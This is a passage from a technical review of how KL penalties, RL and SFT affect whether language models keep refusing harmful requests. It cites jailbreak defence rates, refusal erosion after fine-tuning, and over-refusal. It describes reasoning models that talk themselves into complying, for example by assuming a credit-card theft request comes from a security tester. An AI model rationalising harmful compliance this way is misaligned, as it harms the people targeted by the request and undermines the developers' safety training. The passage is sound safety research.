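Both k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>3</sub> equal the reverse KL on average, and k<sub>3</sub> usually varies less from sample to sample, which made it popular. But *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) and *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) show that a good estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient.

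The problem arises because the samples come from the model. Changing the model's parameters changes both the estimator's value on each response and how often the model gives that response. If a developer puts the estimator in the loss, the software that computes gradients accounts only for the change in the estimator's value.

Each version of the penalty multiplies the gradient of log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) by a different coefficient:

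| Version | Coefficient | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| k<sub>1</sub> in the reward, as in PPO | −log δ | Reduces the reverse KL, as intended |
| k<sub>2</sub> in the loss | −log δ | Reduces the reverse KL, as intended |
| k<sub>3</sub> in the loss, as in GRPO | 1 − δ | Reduces the forward KL instead |
| k<sub>1</sub> in the loss | 1 | None; only adds noise |

The last version fails for the same reason that subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average update. The reference model drops out of the gradient completely. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with this version and β = 0.5, the run was almost indistinguishable from one without a penalty. Someone comparing the two runs could wrongly conclude that KL regularization makes no difference.

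GRPO's version of the penalty does restrain the model, but differently from how its formula suggests. Suppose training has cut the toy model's compliance from 0.70 to 0.001. When the model does comply, δ is 700, so the intended coefficient is −6.6 and GRPO's is −699. Both are negative, so both penalties make compliance more likely again. Such samples are rare, but their average push back towards compliance is still more than 100 times as strong under GRPO as under the intended penalty.

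This leads to a different optimum. Tang and Munos and GX-Chen and colleagues give the solution for a forward-KL penalty as

$$\pi_\star^{\text{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)}$$

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case, this optimum also refuses 66% of the time at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, however, it refuses only 92.3% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the reverse KL. **Two developers could report the same β and be aiming for failure rates of 7.7% and 0.02%.** The 20-to-1 ratio between the refusals is the same in both cases.

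The calculation is exact only when the model makes a single choice among whole responses. GRPO applies the penalty token by token. Tang and Munos show that the result is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the balance between the reward and the penalty.

This matters more when the trained model is far from the model it is compared with. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, k<sub>3</sub> in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at similar distances from the start. The two directions of KL are nearly equal when the models are close. They then distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the 8-billion one. These two models began far apart, and the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL while k<sub>3</sub> made little progress. Teaching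 a compliant model to refuse harmful prompts is probably more like the second case, because its behaviour on those prompts has to change a lot.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested whether the choice affects generalization by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and also testing them on college physics, chemistry and biology. Putting k<sub>3</sub> in the reward made training collapse, and putting k<sub>1</sub> in the loss often made it unstable. PPO's and GRPO's versions were both stable, but PPO's did better. At β = 0.05, PPO's relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on the science questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science, so PPO's correct gradient does not consistently help most on unfamiliar tasks.

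### Varying the penalty in safety training

Developers often use a very small KL penalty in safety training. For example, the GRPO runs in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used β = 10<sup>−3</sup>, with the k<sub>3</sub> estimator of KL in the loss. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead adjusted β to keep the final divergence within bounds, and added harmless prompts to prevent over-refusal. To isolate the penalty's effect, we need runs that differ only in β.

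Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Instincts* for a method that rewards confidence. They had noticed that models which already refuse fairly well are more certain of each token when they refuse than when they give a harmful answer. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model gives one next token most of the probability. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, entropy averaged 0.48 per token in safe responses and 1.16 in harmful ones. They trained with a form of GRPO, using the negative of a response's average entropy as the reward and no labels for which prompts were harmful.

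They trained the models on ordinary prompts, then tested them on 20 kinds of jailbreak. The defence rate is the percentage of attacks that failed. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HumanEval tests programming. The rows for the untrained model and β = 10<sup>−3</sup> come from the main results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the defence rate in those results matches the one in the sweep.

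| β | Defence rate | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3% | 70.9 | 59.1 |
| 10<sup>−2</sup> | 93.6% | – | – |
| 5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 98.3% | 71.6 | 61.3 |
| 10<sup>−3</sup> | 99.1% | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> | 99.7% | Fell by 5.6 points | Fell by 3.7 points |

Each reduction in the penalty made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, so the sweep gives no evidence that the penalty helps refusals generalize. The penalty did protect other abilities. Raising β from 10<sup>−4</sup> to a moderate 5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> avoided the losses in reasoning and programming and lowered defence by only 1.4 points. That difference still matters, because the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.3% to 1.7%.

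The strongest defence may also partly reflect over-refusal. The reward doesn't depend on whether a prompt is harmful, so a confident refusal of a harmless question can score well too. Shen and colleagues attribute the losses at β = 10<sup>−4</sup> to overfitting to refusals, and they saw models occasionally refuse harmless questions later in training. But they did not measure over-refusal on a benchmark such as XSTest, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from recognising harm. The sweep also has no run at β = 0.

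These differences are far larger than expected from the formula for the optimum. With a reward of 0 or 1, the toy model would almost never comply, even at β = 10<sup>−2</sup>. The main models trained for only 30 steps, so they may have stopped well short of any optimum, and the jailbreaks were not among the training prompts. β seems to have affected how far the model moved in a short run.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) had a different aim, training models to avoid bad outputs that are already rare, but it also found that the penalty can work against safety. Penalty coefficients of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty. With a coefficient of 10, making bad outputs rarer near the end of training lowered the total score, which included the penalty. Under a penalty, the model that maximises this score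 always leaves some probability on any bad response the reference model could give, so removing that probability completely lowers the score.

### Generalization or a trade-off

The results on mathematics also look mostly like a trade-off. Shah and colleagues found that raising β lowered accuracy on both mathematics and science questions. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a penalty of β = 0.04 delayed the collapse of a long training run but left the model substantially less accurate than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. The penalty does seem to help stability. When Shah and colleagues trained on responses from out-of-date copies of the model, some runs that were unstable without a penalty stayed stable with a correctly placed one.

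The evidence is mixed on whether a penalty helps with over-refusal. Janiak and colleagues' PPO runs suggest that it can, but the GRPO variant in *Adaptive Safe Context Learning* reduced over-refusal without one. A penalty may be less necessary when training rewards good answers to harmless prompts. GRPO without the penalty also caused little forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*.

Stopping training early might have a similar effect to a penalty. Shen and colleagues found the best balance between safety and other abilities after about 20 to 30 steps, and they suggest controlling this balance with either early stopping or a suitable β. We could conclude that the penalty improves generalisation only if a penalised model resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better than an unpenalised one stopped at the same over-refusal rate.

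## Keeping refusals intact while training on other tasks

A model can stop refusing harmful requests after it is trained on an unrelated task. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful examples did. SFT damages general abilities more than RL does, so RL might also damage refusals less. *Retaining by Doing* doesn't show whether it does, because it averages its safety scores with scores from other tasks.

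### Drift on mathematics and drift on harmful prompts

Shenfeld and colleagues' forgetting law relies on the KL divergence measured on the new task. *TMS* (2026) proves a bound that uses the KL on the prompts that test the old behaviour. If f is a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[f]\right| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)}\right]$$

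where x is drawn from the test prompts and π<sub>0</sub> is the model before the new training. A KL of 0.02 nats on harmful prompts means that the refusal rate can change by at most 20 percentage points. At 0.5 nats the limit is 100 points, so the bound is no longer informative. A small KL on mathematics problems is therefore reassuring only if a model that changes little on mathematics also changes little on harmful prompts.

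Refusals may also be unusually easy to lose. Qi and colleagues argued that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, so a small change there could undo it. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time, and training on mathematics lowers this to 50% without changing anything else. The reverse KL is 0.83 nats for the whole response, or about 0.004 nats per token if responses are 200 tokens long. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, most fine-tuning runs moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. The average KL per token could therefore stay small even if a model lost nearly half its refusals.

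### A bound on safety drift

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study from Amazon, give a theoretical reason to expect RL to preserve refusals. They consider RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, and they include a KL penalty. They assume that each path r a response can take has a fixed probability g(r) of being correct and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe, and that training changes only how often the model takes each path. The best model under the penalty then differs in safety from the reference model by

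$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\star}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}, \qquad w(r) = e^{\,g(r)/\beta}$$

They state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof shows that the bound is exact. If correctness and safety are independent for a given prompt, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

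The independence assumption is easy to satisfy on a request for malware, because a mathematics checker would give every response the same reward. But the formula optimises each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. The theory therefore leaves out the main risk, which is that learning mathematics could change how the model answers other prompts.

Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound on the change in the safety score for when independence fails. The bound is the square root of the χ² divergence between the two models. With a 0/1 reward and a very small β, it is approximately √(1/a − 1), where a is the starting model's success rate. At a success rate of 20%, the bound is 2, which is useless because the safety score can't change by more than 1.

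### Refusals after RL and SFT on mathematics

The experiments are more informative than the theory. Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training on five sets of harmful prompts. Averaged over all comparisons, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after RL and rose by 24.8 percentage points after SFT. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on four of the sets for models trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, along with the models' accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

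| Model | BeaverTails | Hate speech | Physical safety | Q-Harm | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9 | 6.7 | 16 | 10 | 13.3 |
| RL | 15.7 | 6.7 | 14 | 12 | 16.7 |
| SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5 | 5.6 | 35 | 33 | 60.0 |
| SFT (s1.1) | 50.3 | 20.2 | 29 | 45 | 53.3 |

The SFT models are clearly less safe on most of these sets, but they also learned far more. SFT raised the AIME score by 40 points or more, while RL raised it by only 3.4. The two SFT models also came from other developers, who used different data. Because all three ingredients of RL changed along with the data and the amount learned, we can't tell from this comparison which ingredient protected refusals. The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation, since β was only 10<sup>−4</sup> for the team's 7B models and 10<sup>−3</sup> for its 32B model. The team also compared GRPO with REINFORCE++, but both use on-policy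 sampling and negative gradients, so that comparison doesn't separate the effects of those two.

The average improvement after RL is also somewhat misleading. Much of it comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which complied with 62.6% of the BeaverTails requests before training and with 52.6% or 38.0% afterwards, depending on the training run. The three RL models that started from instruction-tuned models, which refused much more often to begin with, all complied with slightly more of the requests after training. RL seems to have preserved most of their refusals.

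That loss can be larger. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used GRPO to teach two models to find greatest common divisors. The last part of pretraining used ordinary web text for the first model and safety-related text for the second. Both reached about 59% accuracy on the new task, but the first model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the second's by 6.1. Training on Countdown gave the same pattern. The RL method was the same for both models, so its components can't explain the difference. The robustness of refusals evidently depends on earlier training too.

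### Models that reason their way out of refusing

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found much larger drops in refusals in reasoning models trained on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems. On StrongREJECT, the starting models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning models did so 60% to 95% of the time. An answer counted as harmful if it gave even one useful detail.

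The reasoning often included an excuse for complying. For example, a model asked how to steal customers' credit card details might assume that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Such excuses appeared for 20% to 60% of the harmful requests that the models complied with, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already recognised that the request was harmful. When asked directly, the models also correctly classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe.

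To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach resampled each sentence containing an excuse until the excuse disappeared, and compared the model's internal activations. The original sentences increased a measure of compliance by 3.1 and reduced a measure of perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements hardly changed either measure. Protecting the first few tokens would not be enough for these models, because the models can initially identify a request as harmful and still comply later.

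Most of the models that Yong and Bach tested had learned to reason through SFT:

| Training listed | Models |
|---|---|
| SFT | Three s1.1 models and two distilled DeepSeek models |
| SFT, then RL | Phi-4-mini-reasoning |
| RL | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL |
| Unknown | rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B |

According to a footnote, Nemotron started from a distilled DeepSeek model, so it had already been through SFT on reasoning. UniReason is therefore the only example of RL alone. Its high attack success rate shows that RL doesn't guarantee that refusals survive, but one model isn't enough to tell whether RL is safer than SFT. The study also doesn't separate the effects of on-policy sampling, negative gradients and KL regularization.

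A small amount of safety data largely fixed the problem. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 STAR-1 safety examples added to its 1,000 reasoning examples. Attack success fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on direct requests, from 92.1% to 14.6% with prefilling and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak. Reasoning accuracy did not fall. The retraining was SFT on fixed responses, so the improvement didn't require on-policy sampling, negative gradients or KL regularization. In about 37% of the safe responses, the model's reasoning still contained an excuse for complying, but the model refused anyway.

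### Refusal training at equal distance

A developer can also try to make refusals more durable before any later training begins. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* does this with FRPO, a modified form of GRPO. It considers every model that later training could produce within a limited KL divergence and tries to maximise the reward of the worst one. With the limit fixed, this amounts to maximising

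$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

minus the usual KL penalty. A smaller λ puts more weight on low-reward responses. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.9, and another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal, but at λ = 0.2 the first scores 0.9 and the second only 0.45. FRPO prefers the consistent model because later training could make the second model's occasional harmful answer much more common.

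In the main comparison, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were trained with GRPO and FRPO on the same prompts and rewards. β was adjusted so that every model ended about 0.1 nats per token from its reference model, and at that distance the GRPO and FRPO models were about equally safe. During later SFT on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the GRPO models had the highest safety reward while the KL was small, but fell below the FRPO models as the KL grew. After SFT on GSM8K, the FRPO models also refused more HarmBench requests than the GRPO models, especially with Mistral. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy was 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, so the FRPO model did not refuse more because it had learned less.

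**Two models equally far from the reference model can therefore differ in how well their refusals last.** Both methods use on-policy sampling, negative gradients and a KL penalty, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when any one of these is removed. The methods differ in how strongly they discourage rare bad responses, partly because they distribute the negative gradient differently.

Among FRPO runs that kept the model helpful and its outputs varied, those with a weaker KL penalty (smaller β) retained more of their safety after later training. A strong penalty during refusal training can keep the model from changing enough to eliminate its remaining harmful responses.

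Later RL also weakened refusals. After GRPO training for helpfulness on UltraFeedback, a set of general requests, the safety-trained models wrote longer responses and gave more detail when answering harmful requests. Safety fell in every model, though less with smaller values of λ. A helpfulness reward may favour detail even when the request is harmful, so it is more likely than a mathematics checker to weaken refusals.

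### How the original refusals were worded

The wording of refusals also affects how well they survive further training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that stock phrases are easy to learn but easy to lose, because they are unlike the model's other writing. They trained base models with SFT on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, varying the responses to the harmful ones. They then trained the models on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that received a harmful answer before and after this second stage.

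| Refusals used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | 49.3 → 74.8 | 23.9 → 86.5 | 41.9 → 79.8 |
| A chat model's usual responses | 46.5 → 63.8 | 18.3 → 73.2 | 37.7 → 68.7 |
| Explanations of the harm | 28.8 → 58.7 | 10.5 → 70.1 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Models trained on explanations remained safest, but they still gave harmful answers to most requests after the second stage. On a matched batch of prompts, the initial loss was 6.74 per token for a stock refusal and 1.23 for explanations, and the gradient in the model's last layer was eight times as large for the stock refusal. This fits the idea that training on responses closer to the model's own writing requires less change to the model. However, the explanations were also longer and more specific to the request, so closeness may not be the only reason more of these refusals lasted.

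Zhang and colleagues also tried the recovery examples that Qi and colleagues proposed to extend safety beyond the first few tokens. With stock refusals on Qwen, the harmful-answer rate rose less during the second stage, from 64.8% to 76.4%, but only because it started higher. The final model was no safer than the one trained without recovery examples, though shallow refusals may still be part of the problem.

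Some refusals trained with DPO were very strong at first but also weakened. After DPO on the original preference pairs, Mistral answered only 0.06% of the harmful requests, but after later SFT on ordinary instructions it answered 75.4%. With pairs chosen from 50 of the model's own responses to each prompt, the rate rose from 0.19% to 71.3%. The other two models also ended 2 to 3 points safer with self-generated pairs. DPO's negative gradient didn't make refusals durable by itself, and self-generated pairs helped only a little. Those pairs also favoured more helpful refusals, so the gain may not come from using the model's own responses.

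### Keeping the model close on alignment data

A developer can also penalise drift on the prompts where behaviour needs to stay the same. In July 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways to do this or something similar. They had a small set of alignment data, meaning examples of the behaviour they wanted to keep:

- mixing the alignment data into the training data, sometimes with extra weight
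- a KL penalty towards the starting model on the alignment data
- keeping the model's internal representations of that data close to the original ones
- removing the part of each update that conflicts with the alignment data
- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned responses
- Safe LoRA and O-LoRA, which restrict the directions in which the weights can change

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to give harmful medical advice. The awas to stop it from behaving badly on other subjects, using about 300 helpful, honest and harmless responses as alignment data. Mixing these into the training data did not help, and giving them more weight improved general behaviour but interfered with learning the medical task. A KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs.

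In another experiment, they taught Gemma 2B to calculate greatest common divisors from examples in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. The KL penalty worked fairly well, but removing conflicting parts of the updates worked best. The results varied a lot between runs. Neither experiment measured refusals, so both provide only indirect evidence about harmlessness.

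Mixing and the KL penalty used the same alignment data, but mixing trained the model to copy responses written elsewhere, while the KL penalty trained it to keep its own original probabilities. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of KL regularization. Training on many responses sampled from the starting model would have almost the same effect as a forward KL penalty, so the KL penalty's advantage may come from using the model's own behaviour as the target. In a reply to a comment, one of the researchers agreed that the source of the responses probably explains the difference, and added that some of the responses were not very aligned to begin with.

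Mixing can work with better data. The 50 STAR-1 examples restored most of s1.1's refusals even though another model had written them. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, mixing in the model's own responses to 5% of the safety prompts during GSM8K training also helped preserve safety. Azarbal and colleagues got better results from mixing when they used a more varied safety dataset.

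The subject of the alignment data also mattered. Examples of correcting a user about capital cities did not stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors, but examples about divisors did. A KL penalty meant to preserve refusals therefore probably needs to be computed on harmful prompts similar to those the model will face.

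## Reward signal, token-level feedback and prompt variety as rival explanations

Researchers who compare RL with SFT usually change more than the sampling, the negative gradient and the KL penalty. The two runs may also differ in their prompts, the weight given to each example, the amount of feedback on each response or the judges used. Any of these differences could make RL look more robust than it is, or hide a real advantage. Most experiments that isolate them use mathematics problems or games, so they provide only indirect evidence about refusals.

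### Prompts that never change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that RL generalises better than SFT in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In GeneralPoints, the model combines four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt states the rule each time. In V-IRL, the model navigates city streets using compass directions in training and directions such as "left" in the test.

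RL (PPO) and further SFT started from the same SFT checkpoint. The table shows the percentage of card problems solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

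Most of the gap between RL and SFT comes from SFT making the model worse. RL's own gains were 3 to 11 points, and they depended partly on feedback that SFT did not use. During RL, a checker identified errors in the model's answer, and the model could then try again. RL with ten rounds of checking improved performance on the unfamiliar card rule by 5.99 points, but RL with one round improved it by only 0.48.

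Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced SFT's collapse to the lack of variety in its training prompts. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every Sokoban training prompt called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", so the model could ignore that part of the prompt. To check whether it did, they built a fake version whose prompt asked for numbers but which accepted only the original words. After SFT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 90% of the fake puzzles and none of the puzzles that did require numbers, which showed that it had learned to play but ignored the prompt's names for the moves.

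Lin and colleagues then changed the training data but kept the same SFT loss. In one version, each Sokoban prompt used four random words as names for the moves and explained what they meant, and the card prompts varied the values of the face cards. In another, the training responses included written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Qwen2.5-7B, then by Llama.

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed as random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | GeneralPoints, Chu and colleagues' test rule |
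|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0 / 0 | 19 / 8 | 6 / 0 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 84 / 85 | 9 / 12 | 7 / 6 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 22 / 21 | 28 / 24 | 86 / 86 |
| SFT, both | 100 / 99 | 40 / 30 | 89 / 89 |
| RL | 55 / 10 | 10 / 2 | 80 / 76 |

Varying the prompts in SFT fixed the failures on renamed moves but hardly helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. Adding written reasoning fixed the failures on the card rule. With both changes, SFT beat RL in every column of the results table.

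This is strong evidence that SFT's loss does not force a model to memorise, but weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task, and they kept only its correct answers. Their RL baseline was also weak in places, with the Llama model solving only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles after RL, and they reported no RL run with varied prompts. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) similarly concludes that SFT can generalise as well as RL on reasoning tasks, given enough data from a suitable source.

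Lin and colleagues also added a KL penalty to SFT with the original prompts, with inconsistent results. At the strongest setting, Llama's success with random symbols rose from 0% to 77%, but Qwen's stayed at 0%. In the card game, the same setting cut Llama's accuracy on the rule it was trained on from 71% to 10%.

Refusal training can also go wrong when the prompts lack variety. If every harmful training prompt is a plain question, the model isn't taught to refuse the same question inside a role-play. The model may also learn to refuse odd-looking prompts in general if all the ones in its training data are harmful. A varied set of harmful and harmless prompts addresses both problems, and a developer can use it with SFT or RL.

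Prompt variety may therefore explain RL's lead on WildJailbreak in Sun and colleagues' comparison, but not its smaller lead in Jia and colleagues' experiment, which gave both methods the same prompts.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

SFT and RL also weight responses differently. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, rewrite the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled the responses itself. If y<sup>*</sup> is the response in the dataset, then

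$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where **1**[y = y<sup>*</sup>] is 1 if the sampled response matches the dataset's and 0 otherwise. This is a policy gradient with an odd reward. The model earns nothing unless it reproduces the dataset's response exactly, and the reward for doing so is larger the less likely the response was. In the toy case from the first section, the reward is 100 for the teacher's refusal and 5 for the model's own. Wu and colleagues argue that this scaling makes training unstable and encourages overfitting to unusual responses.

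Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), takes one line of code. It multiplies the loss on each token by the model's current probability for that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \operatorname{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right]$$

Here sg means the software treats the multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient. DFT has no on-policy sampling, negative gradient or KL penalty.

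Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with written solutions. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

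They also tested DFT on self-generated fixed data. The smaller Qwen model wrote four answers to each question before training, and they kept the correct ones. Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning on these answers scored 24.0%, and DFT scored 35.4%. DPO scored 23.2%, PPO 28.7% and GRPO 32.0%. **Changing only how the loss weighted a fixed set of answers was worth 11 points, and the result beat both RL methods.**

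The derivation suggests weighting whole responses, but that version scored 15.8% in the main experiment, no better than the untrained model, so the theory doesn't fully explain why weighting individual tokens works. Wu and colleagues also sampled all the test answers at a temperature of 1, where unlikely tokens appear fairly often. DFT makes many likely tokens even likelier, so some of its gain may come from sampling fewer unlikely tokens rather than from better mathematical reasoning.

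DFT did worse than SFT when the model had to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces answers to which the model already assigns high probability.

Teaching a compliant model to refuse may be closer to the factual case. Suppose the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and each later token 0.9, given the tokens before it. SFT pushes up a token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.98 for the first token and 0.10 for a later one. DFT multiplies these by p, which leaves about 0.02 and 0.09. SFT would therefore mostly teach the model to start refusing, while DFT would mostly teach it to continue refusals it rarely starts.

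The stock refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* had an initial loss of 6.74 per token, or a typical probability of about 0.1%, so DFT would give them almost no weight. DFT might still help preserve refusals during later training on mathematics, because it changes the model less in response to unfamiliar text. Wu and colleagues tested DFT on mathematics, programming, visual reasoning and factual questions, but not on harmlessness.

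### Sampling one token at a time

Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Token Rollout*, argue that RL generalises better mainly because its data is on-policy. At each position in a fixed response from the dataset, their method samples 256 candidates for the next token from the current model. A candidate that matches the dataset's token earns a reward of 1, and any other earns a reward that they set to −0.1. The method then moves to the next position in the dataset's response, regardless of what the model sampled.

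With β = 0, this is DFT with some added noise, as Ming and colleagues point out, because the model samples the correct token about as often as its probability implies. The penalty changes less than it appears to, because subtracting a constant from every reward has no average effect. Giving −0.1 to every wrong token therefore has the same average effect as giving 1.1 to the right token and nothing to the others. The match is not exact here because Ming and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1.3, which makes the penalty slightly favour tokens that the model already finds likely.

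They trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | SFT | β = 0 | β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 35.3 | 35.8 |
| | Programming | 52.9 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| | General reasoning | 20.7 | 21.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 37.0 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| | Programming | 65.6 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
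| | General reasoning | 30.4 | 30.6 | 31.6 |

The version without a penalty achieved most of the improvement over SFT, and the penalty added at most about a point, so the experiment supports loss weighting more than on-policy sampling. The method also doesn't train the model to recover from a bad opening, because the text before each sampled token always comes from the dataset. Ming and colleagues did not test refusals.

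### Feedback on every token

RL usually gives sparse feedback, one score for a whole response, while SFT and distillation give dense feedback, a target for every token. If a response opens with a refusal and then complies, GRPO may penalise every token, including the refusal. A teacher that assesses each token can leave the refusal alone and correct the point where the model starts to comply. A teacher can also correct the model when every response in a group complies, whereas GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

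Token-level feedback can't explain why RL would beat SFT, because SFT already has it. It could explain why on-policy distillation sometimes beats RL, and it could hide a benefit of on-policy sampling when researchers compare RL with SFT.

In *Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026), the AI infrastructure company Baseten tried to separate the effect of token-level feedback from that of on-policy sampling. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on harmful and sensitive prompts from BeaverTails. The target behaviour came from a constitution, a written statement of principles adapted from Anthropic's. Baseten gave the constitution to the teacher or judge, but not to the model being trained.

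| Method | Who wrote the responses | Feedback | Rejection of nonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | The model, during training | Every token | Improved |
| Off-policy self-distillation | The same model with the constitution in its prompt | Every token | No improvement |
| GRPO | The model, during training | One score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No improvement |
| SFT on revised responses | The model, before training | Every token | No improvement |

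The test was BullshitBench, a set of nonsensical questions, such as how to restructure code review once developers accept every AI suggestion unedited. Baseten used 50 of these and rewrote another 50 as sensible questions. The model trained with on-policy self-distillation rejected more of the nonsensical questions and stayed about as helpful as the starting model on the sensible ones.

Baseten concludes that neither dense feedback nor on-policy sampling is enough alone. The two kinds of self-distillation can be compared fairly directly, because they share a teacher, a constitution and a training objective. But the feedback on each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. On average this is negative for text the student wrote and positive for text the teacher wrote, so changing the sampling also changed how much the training penalised tokens. GRPO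 differed in more ways, since another model judged its responses, partly for tone.

The study also tested only one 4-billion-parameter model on 50 questions, and it didn't measure attack success on harmful requests or jailbreaks. Rejecting a confused question about code review is some evidence that the model applies a principle beyond its training prompts, but it doesn't show that the model would resist an attacker.

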